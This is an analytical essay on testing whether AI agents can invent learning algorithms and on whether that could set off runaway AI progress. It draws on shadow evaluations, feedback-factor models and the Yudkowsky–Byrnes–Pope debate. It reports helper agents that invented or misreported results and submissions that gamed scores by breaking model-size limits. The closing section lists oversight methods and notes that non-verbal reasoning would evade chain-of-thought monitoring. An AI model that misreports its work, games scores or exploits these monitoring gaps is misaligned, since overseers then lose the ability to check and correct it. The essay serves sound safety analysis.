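A computer can mark a test that has a fixed score, but the score also gives the agent a target. Researchers seldom have such a target, and an agent past the algorithm-design threshold might not need one. Peer review is the usual alternative, but reviewers often disagree. When two committees at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and announce only the accepted ones.

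In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then had researchers who had written the original papers grade the result. Because the submissions were unpublished, the agent could not look up the answers. It had six days for each question, with $3,000 of language-model use, further computing for experiments and access to the web.

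One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built to handle. Neither called for a learning algorithm, but both required judgement that isn't needed when there is a fixed score. The authors gave the first paper 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments, repairing faulty computing environments and writing complete papers. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own early ones, but the agents rejected them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other dropped six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could exist. Viet Nguyen,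 the author who graded it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

Automated reviewers identified many of the same faults, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than trying a new approach. This would seriously hinder algorithm design, where most ideas fail at first and a researcher must decide whether the idea or the experiment is at fault.

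Two failures are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. If agents had a 30 per cent chance of producing an acceptable paper, the median guess among the project's collaborators beforehand, they would still fail twice in a row about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Ruling out a 10 per cent success rate with 95 per cent confidence would take 29 consecutive failures. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and several of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. The result is more persuasive than two rejections alone because the same faults appeared when the researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

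### Setting the computing budget

More time would probably not have helped the agents. Both Claude runs ended with less than half of the language-model budget spent, although the agents could check the balance at any time. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one on a larger scale. An evaluator who reports only the size of a budget therefore omits important information about how the agent used it.

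Lyu and colleagues tested how well agents divide computing among experiments. On five tasks about training language models, an agent could normally make three runs with a model of 345 million weights. In a modified version, it could divide the computing for the first two runs among up to 20 tests on models of different sizes, as a researcher might. Scores generally fell in the modified version, even though the extra freedom should have helped. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its computing budget.

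Computing budgets also affect whether a new algorithm is useful. Suppose a search uses 500 small training runs, each needing 1 per cent of the computing of a full-sized run, and finds a rule that reduces the computing for a full-sized run by 3 per cent. The search has used as much computing as five full runs, so it takes about 167 full runs with the new rule to save that amount, or fewer if a company uses the rule for a much larger model. Evaluators should count the computing needed to use a model as well as to train it, since an ensemble of five models can be more accurate than one but need five times as much computing to run.

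### When the best of 700 changes is worthless

In a long search, chance can make a useless change look like an improvement. Suppose an agent tries 700 changes to a training program, about as many as autoresearch tried in its best-known run, and none of them has any effect. Scores still vary, because each run starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order. Assume each score is the baseline's true average plus independent normal noise.

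A single worthless change has about one chance in 1,000 of scoring at least 3.1 standard deviations above the baseline. The chance that all 700 stay below that level is

0.999^700 ≈ 0.50

Even if none of the 700 changes is a real improvement, an evaluator should expect the best one to look about 3.1 standard deviations better than the baseline by chance. The same result would be strong evidence of a real improvement if the experiment had tested only one change.

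With a baseline of 50.0 points and a standard deviation of 0.2, the winner would score about 50.6. The remedy is to rerun it with new seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. If the change is worthless, its average over five new runs should be about 50.0, with a standard error of 0.2/√5, or about 0.09. A real gain of 0.6 points would be nearly seven standard errors above the baseline. The evaluator must leave the original score out of the average, because the search picked the change for that score.

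Rerunning several finalists and choosing the best still overstates the winner's result, though by less. Among 20 finalists with no real improvement and five new runs each, the best average would be about 0.17 points too high. The final choice therefore needs its own fresh runs.

The effect is smaller but still present in shorter searches. If all 63 variants POISE tried were no better than the baseline, the best would still look about 2.3 standard deviations better. *When AI Designs AI* counted the best of up to ten submissions, which would raise the result by an average of up to 1.5 standard deviations if the submissions were equally good and their errors independent. Some of the ten successes therefore might not be repeated in a rerun, although published human records can benefit from the same kind of selection.

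### New tasks and larger models

Repeating training with new random seeds accounts for luck in training, but not for luck in the choice of test questions. An algorithm may improve results only on the questions that guided the search, and repeating the test on those questions won't reveal this. Lyu and colleagues observed this problem in *MLS-Bench* when they tested two methods that search longer, one that evolved a population of programs and one that kept training the language model on its results. They let the system see two of a task's three settings and hid the third. Scores on the visible settings held steady or rose, while scores on the hidden one fell.

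A system searching for a learning algorithm should never receive scores from the final test tasks. *DiscoGen* (2026), which automatically generates algorithm-discovery tasks, follows this principle by reporting results separately for "meta-train" tasks, used to develop an algorithm, and "meta-test" tasks, used to check whether it works elsewhere. Generating tasks automatically also makes it easier to replace a test that developers have seen too often.

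Whether a method still works at larger sizes needs a separate check. Lyu and colleagues use a smaller version of a task only if it ranks existing human-designed methods in their published order. This precaution is sensible, but a small test that ranks old methods correctly can still give the wrong result for a new one. VeLO, the learned update rule, fell behind only above roughly 500 million weights, so a test that stopped at 345 million would not have shown the problem. The method that Claude agents found for supervising a stronger model also failed to transfer cleanly to the models Anthropic sells.

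Testing an algorithm at several model sizes, rather than one, shows how its benefit changes as models grow. If it saves 4 per cent of the computing at 50 million weights, 2 per cent at 200 million and 1 per cent at 800 million, the saving halves each time the model grows fourfold. If that trend continued, the saving would be roughly 0.1 per cent at about 50 billion weights. A saving of 2 per cent at all three sizes would be more valuable, even though it is lower at 50 million weights.

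### Reinventing a known method

A rediscovery test uses a problem that someone has already solved. The evaluator knows that a good answer exists and can recognise it, but must make sure that the model isn't recalling it from its training data. The cleanest way is to train a language model only on text from before the method was published. To test for the transformer, for example, developers could use text only up to the end of 2016 and ask the model for a better way to process long texts. Training a new model for each method is prohibitively expensive, though, and a model restricted to older text might also be worse at programming.

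Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper approach, called unlearning, in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They used a version of GRPO to train a finished language model not to reveal one algorithm, rewarding it for readable answers that left the algorithm out. Then they gave the model a programming problem that required a method as fast as that algorithm, along with a tool for running code and feedback on failed attempts. They did this for 20 classic algorithms and three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. None of the 20 is a learning algorithm, so the study tests the ability to invent algorithms in general.

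Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model in 128 attempts each. The models did better on algorithms with a simple central idea. Feedback on failed attempts raised one model's success rate from 20.5 to 30.1 per cent, but didn't increase the number of algorithms the model could recover.

A pass in this test can be misleading because unlearning is incomplete. One model reinvented Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network, in 55.5 per cent of attempts, but it had shown knowledge of the algorithm in 28 per cent of the questions that checked whether it had forgotten it. Its result for Huffman coding, a method of compressing data, is better evidence. The model reinvented that method in 93.8 per cent of attempts after showing knowledge of it in under 2 per cent of the checks.

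The wording of the problem can also help the model. The prompt for Dijkstra's algorithm included an instruction to invent a method and specified how its running time should grow with the size of the network. Inventors usually don't know that a fast method exists or how fast it is, and someone who does can discard slower ideas at once.

Failures are also ambiguous, since unlearning can damage other abilities. After one model unlearned the inverse Burrows-Wheeler transform, a text-compression step, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2 to 45.6 per cent, so its failure to reinvent the method may partly reflect that damage. Its failure with Strassen's algorithm, a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, is easier to interpret. The model never found the algorithm without hints but succeeded in 88.3 per cent of attempts when the prompt described the steps, so it lacked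 the idea rather than the ability to write the program.

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate after unlearning as an approximate upper limit on what a model could invent, because some memory probably remains. Unlearning also damages other abilities, so the limit might sometimes be too low, and larger models might do better. A separate experiment suggests that memory matters a great deal. When the researchers left the models' knowledge intact but stopped them from writing an algorithm's name, the average success rate fell by 23.2 percentage points.

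The nearest precedent for learning algorithms is AutoML-Zero's rediscovery of backpropagation. The search started from empty programs and drew on no existing literature, but people had limited it to operations that a two-layer network needs. A rediscovery test has to control for both what the system can recall from the literature and what people have built into the search.

### Recalled literature, gamed scores and hidden help

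An agent can recall existing methods even without web access. In *When AI Designs AI*, the agents that could search the web looked for existing methods in only 2 of 60 attempts, which suggests that they relied mainly on what their language models had learned in training. Lyu and colleagues turn off web search and include the strongest human method they can reproduce as a baseline, so that an agent can't easily win by copying a known one. This works unless the model remembers a better method that the researchers missed. Unpublished problems, as in the shadow evaluations, offer stronger protection. When an agent produces something that looks new, specialists should still search the literature, since a new name and rewritten code can conceal an old idea.

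Agents can also raise a score without improving the learning algorithm, most simply by making the model bigger. In *MLS-Bench*, some submissions beat the best human methods only because they exceeded the limit on model size, and the evaluation program rejects them. A limit on the number of weights doesn't prevent an agent from using each weight more often, so evaluators should also limit the total computation. The scoring program and the final test data should be on a separate machine that the agent can't alter or read. Someone should then read the code and the record of the run. Kirgis and colleagues did this and found no significant cheating. In five cases a helper agent had invented or misreported a result, and the main agent, which had instructions to check, caught all five.

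Human help is harder to see because much of it comes before the run. People choose the problem, the starting code and the part to change, and they often revise their instructions after watching earlier attempts fail. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, told the agents to spend a minimum amount of time exploring because agents in trial runs had settled on an idea too soon. They also published a list of their interventions during the runs: repairing a software fault, extending the deadline by 24 hours and asking for clearer writing. Without that list, readers could not know that none of the interventions supplied a research idea.

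Help after the run matters as much as help before it. If an agent produces 20 algorithms and a researcher picks the good one, the researcher has done part of the design. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the instructions and the number of attempts in advance, publishing every result, and making the system choose which algorithm to submit. They can also repeat the test with less help each time, first naming the component to improve, then naming only the goal.

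### Results that would show a crossing

A convincing demonstration might begin with 20 sealed problems from researchers who have found a better learning algorithm but not yet published it. Their results prove that improvement is possible, and the solutions can't have been in the system's training data. For each problem, the system receives the data, a strong human method with its code, a computing budget and a single instruction to make this kind of model learn better. Nobody tells it which component to change, intervenes or chooses among the results. The system submits one algorithm per problem.

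Outside evaluators then train models with each submission on fresh seeds, hidden tasks and at least three sizes, the largest well beyond what the system had enough compute to try. The human method gets the same amount of tuning. An algorithm passes if its advantage persists across tasks and sizes and a worthless change would produce an advantage that large at most one time in 20. If all 20 submissions in a test were worthless, about one would pass by luck on average, and four or more would pass less than 2 per cent of the time.

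Four passes would establish that the system can improve learning. For each pass to count toward the algorithm-design threshold, the system's method must also change the architecture, the objective or the update rule in a way that specialists can't find in earlier work, and it must keep its advantage when the human method uses the same settings. The changes don't need to be a new paradigm. If a second group obtained similar results on new problems, it would be hard to deny that the system had crossed the threshold.

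None of the studies described here comes close to showing this combination. The *MLS-Bench* agents worked on components that people had chosen, and the agents in the shadow evaluations chose their own approach but failed. A system that passed only after someone named the component would have the inventive ability without the autonomy. If a system succeeded only on small models, its algorithms might be useful there, but they would give little reason to expect improvements in large models.

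Failing such a test would be weaker evidence than passing it, because the system might have done better with better instructions or software. Outsiders may also be unable to test the most capable system. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research.

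## Whether new learning algorithms would speed up further progress

A system that passed such a test would have shown that it can improve how other models learn. The improved models might then design better algorithms, speeding up further progress, as Good argued in 1965. Alternatively, each improvement might make the next one harder to find, in which case the benefit could be modest and brief.

### The feedback factor

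The feedback factor, k, is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. Suppose a new learning algorithm brings a gain of 1. If k is 0.8, models trained with it find a further gain of 0.8, which leads to another of 0.64, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

Each round adds less than the one before, so the total never exceeds five times the first gain. If k is 1.1, each round adds 10 per cent more than the last and the total has no limit. Counting the first gain as round one, the totals are:

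| k | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 18.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | None |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | None |

The early rounds are weak evidence of which kind of process is under way. After five rounds, a loop that will stop at 20 has reached 4.5, and one that will grow forever has reached 6.1. Measurements of AI progress are too rough to distinguish the two reliably.

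A loop with k below 1 rules out runaway growth, but its effects can still be very large, depending on the unit. If one unit is a halving of the computing power needed to train a given model, a k of 0.8 turns one halving into five, and training the model then takes a thirty-second of the original computing power.

### Time, and ideas that get harder to find

The feedback factor doesn't specify how long a round takes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. In a pile, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The pile's k reached 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of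 fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a k of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

In AI, much of the delay comes from training. Suppose k is 1.1 and each round takes six months to design an algorithm, test it and train a large model with it. Ten rounds would then take five years, but if each round took a week, they would take ten weeks. A system that could write a successor's weights or code directly would therefore speed up progress even if its k were no higher, but no existing method can do this for a general-purpose model.

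*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, calls the length of a round the generation time and examines how it limits growth. It uses a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers and so double their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that takes six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

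That result requires the length of each round to shrink towards zero. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five take 46.5 months, and after that the pace settles at 12 doublings a year. According to the paper, some such floor is very likely, so faster-than-exponential growth should be much easier to achieve than growth that becomes infinite at a definite date. The distinction is not very reassuring, since 12 doublings a year is a 4,096-fold improvement. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

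A constant k is also unrealistic, because researchers usually find the easy ideas first. If k starts at 1.1 and falls by 0.05 each round, the total after ten rounds is 8.9 instead of 15.9, and by then the gains are fading. Economists describe this with the returns to research, r. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) defines r so that doubling the research input multiplies the output by 2^r. If r is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers eventually makes software about 1.6 times as efficient.

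When AI systems are the researchers, r can take the place of k. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who then achieve another r doublings of efficiency. If r is above 1, this creates a runaway loop. If r is 0.7, one initial doubling leads to about 3.3 doublings in total, a tenfold gain. This calculation assumes that progress needs only more researchers, the assumption critics dispute most.

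### The case for a sudden jump

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper argues that the answer depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He describes three scenarios. In the "fizzle", returns grow only with the logarithm of the work invested. If 1,000 units of work bring an improvement of 6.908 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), reinvesting that improvement raises the total to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. The other two scenarios depend on k, the average number of similar-sized improvements that each improvement leads to. In the "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as in the world economy, and AI gradually raises the rate of growth. In the "explosion", k is far above 1 and each round of improvement takes little time.

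He argues for the explosion by extending his earlier point that human culture is only weakly self-improving. An AI could use its gains to make itself larger, run faster and improve its basic learning procedures, which people have not been able to do with their brains. He adds that human evolution did not need ten times as long for each successive gain in intelligence, which suggests that returns on improving a mind don't fall off steeply. He calls this point incredibly oversimplified, and natural selection works very differently from a research programme.

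In the explosion scenario, the AI rewrites its own software or acquires more hardware without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Better software would be like the prompt neutrons in a nuclear reaction, which are released immediately, and new factories would be like the delayed ones. But a new learning algorithm for neural networks usually has no effect until someone has trained a model with it, so even software improvements involve a delay. Yudkowsky presented the size of k, the average number of further improvements each improvement triggers, as an open problem. Fermi could predict which layer of bricks would start his reaction because he understood uranium, but nobody understood learning algorithms that well.

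Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion in *Foom & Doom 1* without relying on self-improvement. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and researchers have yet to discover. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a largely uniform learning algorithm that starts with almost no knowledge. The instructions for building the brain fit in a small genome, and brains of the same design learned to farm, do science and fly to the Moon. Nobody knows how the cortex's algorithm works, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

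Byrnes guesses that a system based on this core could be trained and run at human level on about one gaming graphics card. That would be a thousandth of the computing power developers used to train language models in 2022. He also thinks going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use an estimate that ordinary algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a thousandfold saving would take more than six years. On Byrnes's account, it could arrive almost at once, whatever the value of k.

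He doubts that AI agents will find the new paradigm. He expects language models to help the way research tools such as software libraries and search engines always have. He also says he isn't sure it matters, because the danger that concerns him begins after the discovery. His forecast could therefore still hold even if AI systems don't reach the algorithm-design threshold before the jump.

The cortex shows that a better algorithm exists, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm is easy to find or needs little compute to run. Byrnes's estimate that one graphics card would be enough depends on his contested views about which computations the brain performs. He qualifies his figure for the research needed with "maybe".

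### The case for gradual change

Byrnes estimates that probably more than 95 per cent of people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Many of them question whether k = 1 is an important threshold. They expect k to pass 1 well before anything dramatic happens, because each round will still be slow by human standards, as in Fermi's pile. Progress would accelerate over years, and people could forecast it by extending existing trends.

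Their main argument is that improving AI is one job among many, and nothing obvious makes AI unusually good at it. A system that can outdo human AI researchers should therefore arrive at about the same time as systems that can outdo other professionals, and after AI has surpassed people at a good share of tasks. Some parts of AI research will be automated while people still add value in others, and companies will copy one another's improvements, as they do now. On this view, the first AI system to double the pace of AI research will appear when similar systems already earn enormous sums in other fields.

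Those who expect a jump answer that the important threshold need not involve self-improvement. Human brains differ modestly from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans developed science, and they developed all the sciences within a few centuries. An AI system might likewise cross a threshold and become capable in many fields at once. Some who hold this view concede that self-modification may matter less than they once thought, because it is harder to start in a huge, opaque network than in a cleanly designed program. The dispute is then mostly about whether abilities arrive in jumps, and less about k.

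So far, the record of AI coding systems supports the view that progress will be gradual. These systems learned to program with the same languages and tools that people use, and took several years to go from completing single lines of code to completing whole projects. But they all come from one paradigm that companies have steadily scaled up, so their smooth progress is limited evidence about what happens when someone finds a new paradigm.

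For that case, gradualists argue that before anyone has the complete algorithm, somebody will have a cruder version that needs far more computing power, and a company with a large cluster can run it. Suppose the finished algorithm needs one graphics card and a company owns 100,000 chips of similar power. The company could already use a version 100,000 times less efficient, if the work can be divided among the chips. At a threefold improvement a year, it would take more than ten years to get from that version to the finished one. Companies could also combine the cruder version with language models, which would make the transition more gradual still.

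Gradualists also doubt that a simple core implies quick progress. A 30-page guide could explain the essentials of a modern language model, but reaching today's systems took years of work. In Go, where a program learned from scratch by playing itself, one gradualist estimate is that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times as much computing.

Critics of the gradualist view reply that a brain-like system might do nothing impressive until nearly all its parts are in place. Similarly, an engineer copying a steam engine piece by piece would have a machine that did nothing until the last piece went in, even though the original inventors had improved it in small steps. And if Byrnes is right about the graphics card, a 300-fold increase in computing means 300 cards, which a small company could afford. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how inefficient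 the first useful version would be. A system that beat language models at something important while using far more computing would support the gradualists.

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* calls a related forecast very unlikely. In that forecast, AI goes from doubling the speed of progress to multiplying it by 100 within a few years, even counting the time experiments take. The article also finds no sign that language models are following the path of AlphaGo, the program whose narrow training took it far beyond any human player.

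### What earlier attempts suggest

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, bases a more direct objection on experience. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, written in early 2023, he lists methods that sound as if they should lead to runaway improvement. Researchers had trained networks to learn faster, let networks edit their own weights, used program search to look for better update rules, and even had learned optimizers optimize themselves. "Mostly, these don't work very well," he writes, and he argues that the methods that do work have become part of ordinary practice, with progress that has been fast but smooth.

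VeLO fits his description, since it did well on small tasks but failed on large models. DiscoRL and language-model agents have since had more success. Even so, nobody has reported using a discovered rule to improve the search for rules and then finding a better rule. In terms of the feedback factor, these projects produced a first gain, but no one has measured a second.

Yudkowsky's side can answer that the designing systems in these experiments were weak. A learned optimizer can't reason about optimizers, read a paper or work out why a run failed. A low k for such systems may therefore be little evidence that k would be low for more capable ones. The answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any failure can be blamed on insufficient ability. It would be more convincing if k rose measurably as the designing systems improved.

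Another reason Pope expects smooth progress is that he thinks powerful abilities come mostly from simple learning procedures applied to complex data, and that data accounts for most of the difference between a network that processes images and one that generates text. If so, a better procedure would help less than Byrnes expects, because a system using it would still need to learn the same knowledge of the world. Byrnes can point out that a person learns from a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model, which suggests that a better procedure could extract much more from the same data.

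### Computing power and experiments

Each candidate algorithm needs at least one training run, so a lack of computing power can delay progress even when a designer has unlimited ideas. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that only 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

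How much new learning algorithms would speed up further progress depends on whether additional research labour can replace experiments. Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of labour and experimental computing. With computing fixed, a hundred times as much labour then gives ten times the effort. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, extra labour adds nothing once the chips are fully occupied. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to determine which description fits AI research better by studying how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing. Their results were inconclusive.

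Current agents don't appear to be good at saving computing power. When Lyu and colleagues let agents divide a computing budget between small and large tests, scores generally fell. A much better designer might predict more results without running experiments, but not all of them, because some depend on facts about data and large networks that nobody has recorded.

The gains from new algorithms may also depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress in the initial training of language models has been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over five years, these rates compound to about 98-fold for the largest models and about 8-fold for small ones. An estimate taken from the largest models would therefore overstate the gains from better algorithms at a laboratory whose computing power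 had stopped growing.

An extreme model shows how progress could stall. Let A be the quality of the algorithm, T the training computing, and capability

C = min(A, T) × T

With T at 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving A from 100 to 1,000 has no effect without more chips. In this model, an AI system could therefore keep inventing better learning algorithms without becoming more capable.

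Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less discouraging explanation of Gundlach's finding. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year and looked for algorithms that would use them. If chips became the limit, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed supply. If this explanation is right, the historical pattern reflects what researchers wanted and is a poor guide to what is possible. No experiment has yet distinguished these explanations. One test would be to have agents search for algorithms at a fixed small scale for a long time and see how quickly the gains run out.

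### An estimate of the feedback factor

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, have made the most explicit attempt to measure whether AI progress can accelerate on its own. They ask whether the growth rate of AI capabilities would rise if human labour and computing power stayed fixed. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

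They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows about 2.7-fold, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The condition then holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

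The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies could not yet establish that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point. The product of the three quantities, which works as a feedback factor for percentage gains, is then

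1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms would lead to a further 0.56 per cent, and eventually to about 2.3 per cent in total. This would be a useful boost, but well short of runaway progress. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure for productivity is very likely too high. If AI had only doubled productivity, k would be 0.28 rather than 0.56.

Other inputs give quite different answers. The return to research depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the paper lists several estimates. With everything else the same, they imply:

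| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | k |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (the paper's choice) | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.10 | 1.18 |

The last row uses an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that covers every stage of training. If that estimate is right and the fourfold gain in productivity is real, k is already above 1. The estimate also averages over the whole period. If productivity had stayed flat for the first eight points and quadrupled over the next eight, the recent k would be about 1.1 even with the paper's choice of return. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect of each point is growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

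The estimate may be too high. Staff who report a fourfold gain are describing their own work, and labour is only one part of research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms have not, the return to research is below 1. A k below 1 is therefore the better guess, but the data can't support much confidence in it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also points out that a measurement over a limited period can't establish what k will be later, so even a precise figure would leave its future value uncertain.

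Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 also thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. In a pilot study by the evaluation organisation METR, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective computing (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, was 8 per cent.

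### How algorithm design differs from coding

Much of what AI has automated so far is coding and running experiments. The gains from this work may be limited, because code that already uses a chip well can't get much faster on it. Learning algorithms have had much more room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If Byrnes is right about the brain, learning algorithms still have a good deal of room to improve.

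Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to show why improving only one part of training may not be enough to sustain growth. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can never fall by more than half, so the growth spurt ends. The same limit applies to a research project in which AI speeds up only part of the work. If AI could improve both processes 100-fold, the cost of training would fall 100-fold.

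The best reason to think that the algorithm-design threshold matters for the pace of progress is that human ideas could become the bottleneck. If people still have to invent the learning algorithms, faster coding will speed up progress only briefly, until it is limited by how quickly people come up with new ideas. A system that could supply those ideas could sustain the faster pace. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a more demanding threshold that some analysts consider critical, a system that handles the entire cycle from choosing research questions to testing and refining new AI. Algorithm design is one part of that cycle, and any other part that people still did by hand could become the new bottleneck.

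A better learning algorithm also reduces the computing needed for experiments. If a new update rule halves the computing needed to train a model, the same chips can test twice as many ideas at the same model size. Faster code has this effect too, but only until the chip reaches its maximum speed. If each new generation of algorithms needs larger models to show its benefits, however, the extra capacity will go into larger tests rather than more tests.

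However, new learning algorithms are slow to check. A programmer can find out in minutes whether a change makes code faster, but checking a new architecture takes many training runs, some at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, and less with architectures. An AI company could therefore do its engineering far faster while developing new learning algorithms at nearly the same rate.

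The loop might also improve AI only at the tasks it requires. A system could become very good at raising benchmark scores and training efficiency, and so at producing its successor, without getting much better at running a business or treating patients. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) questions the common inference that general superintelligence would soon follow the automation of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, but they think a new learning algorithm could turn a narrow acceleration into a broad one. For example, a narrow system trying to improve its benchmark results might discover a method that learns from very few examples and keeps updating its weights while in use. Models trained with that method could then learn the other tasks.

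The effect on later progress depends heavily on what kind of algorithm the system finds. By the paper's conversion, an update rule that cuts training compute by 3 per cent would add about 0.2 points on the Epoch index. At 9 per cent a point, that would raise research effort by less than 2 per cent. The thousandfold reduction that Byrnes imagines would add about 45 points, nearly three times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Nobody has data on how research responds to a jump of that size, and the conversion might not hold. The estimates of k cover small and moderate improvements, which are also the only kind that AI systems have been able to design so far.

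## Consequences for alignment, oversight and limits on computing power

A feedback factor below 1 would rule out runaway progress, but other dangers would remain. An AI system that invents learning algorithms could produce models that people don't understand and that today's safety methods don't apply to. It could also reduce the compute needed to train capable models enough that they fall outside laws that apply only above a certain amount of training compute.

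### Which safety methods would carry over

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. The methods for doing this, and for noticing when it has failed, have grown up around language models. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about an American AI company called OpenBrain, describes many of them in its technical notes. Each works only if the model has certain properties:

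| Method | How it works | What must be true of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | People or other models read the text that the model writes while it works on a problem | It reasons in words, and the words reflect its reasoning |
| Training on written rules | The model memorises a list of rules and learns to reason about them | It understands language, and training makes it follow the rules as well as recite them |
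| Probes | A small detector learns which internal activity goes with deception or other bad behaviour | The activity means the same in use as it did in the examples |
| Circuit analysis | Researchers trace the parts of the network that do a particular job | Its parts have separate jobs that people can identify |
| Honeypots | Testers stage a chance to misbehave unobserved | It can't tell the test from real use |
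| Monitoring by a weaker model | A less capable but more trusted model checks the outputs | Its work is simple enough for the weaker model to follow |
| Model organisms | Researchers train models to misbehave, then see which methods correct them | It resembles the models in the experiment |

Most algorithms that AI systems have invented so far leave these properties unchanged. POISE, for example, changed how rewards become updates, but the model it trained was still a transformer that reasoned in text.

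A change of architecture could do more damage to oversight. A language model that reasons in text has to reduce each intermediate result to a token. With 100,000 possible tokens, each one carries about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000). The list of numbers that the network passes between its layers can hold over 1,000 times as much. If the network fed that list back to its early layers instead of writing text, it could reason for longer, but not in words. Researchers at Meta published a version of this idea in 2024, and in the scenario OpenBrain builds it into a model called Agent-3.

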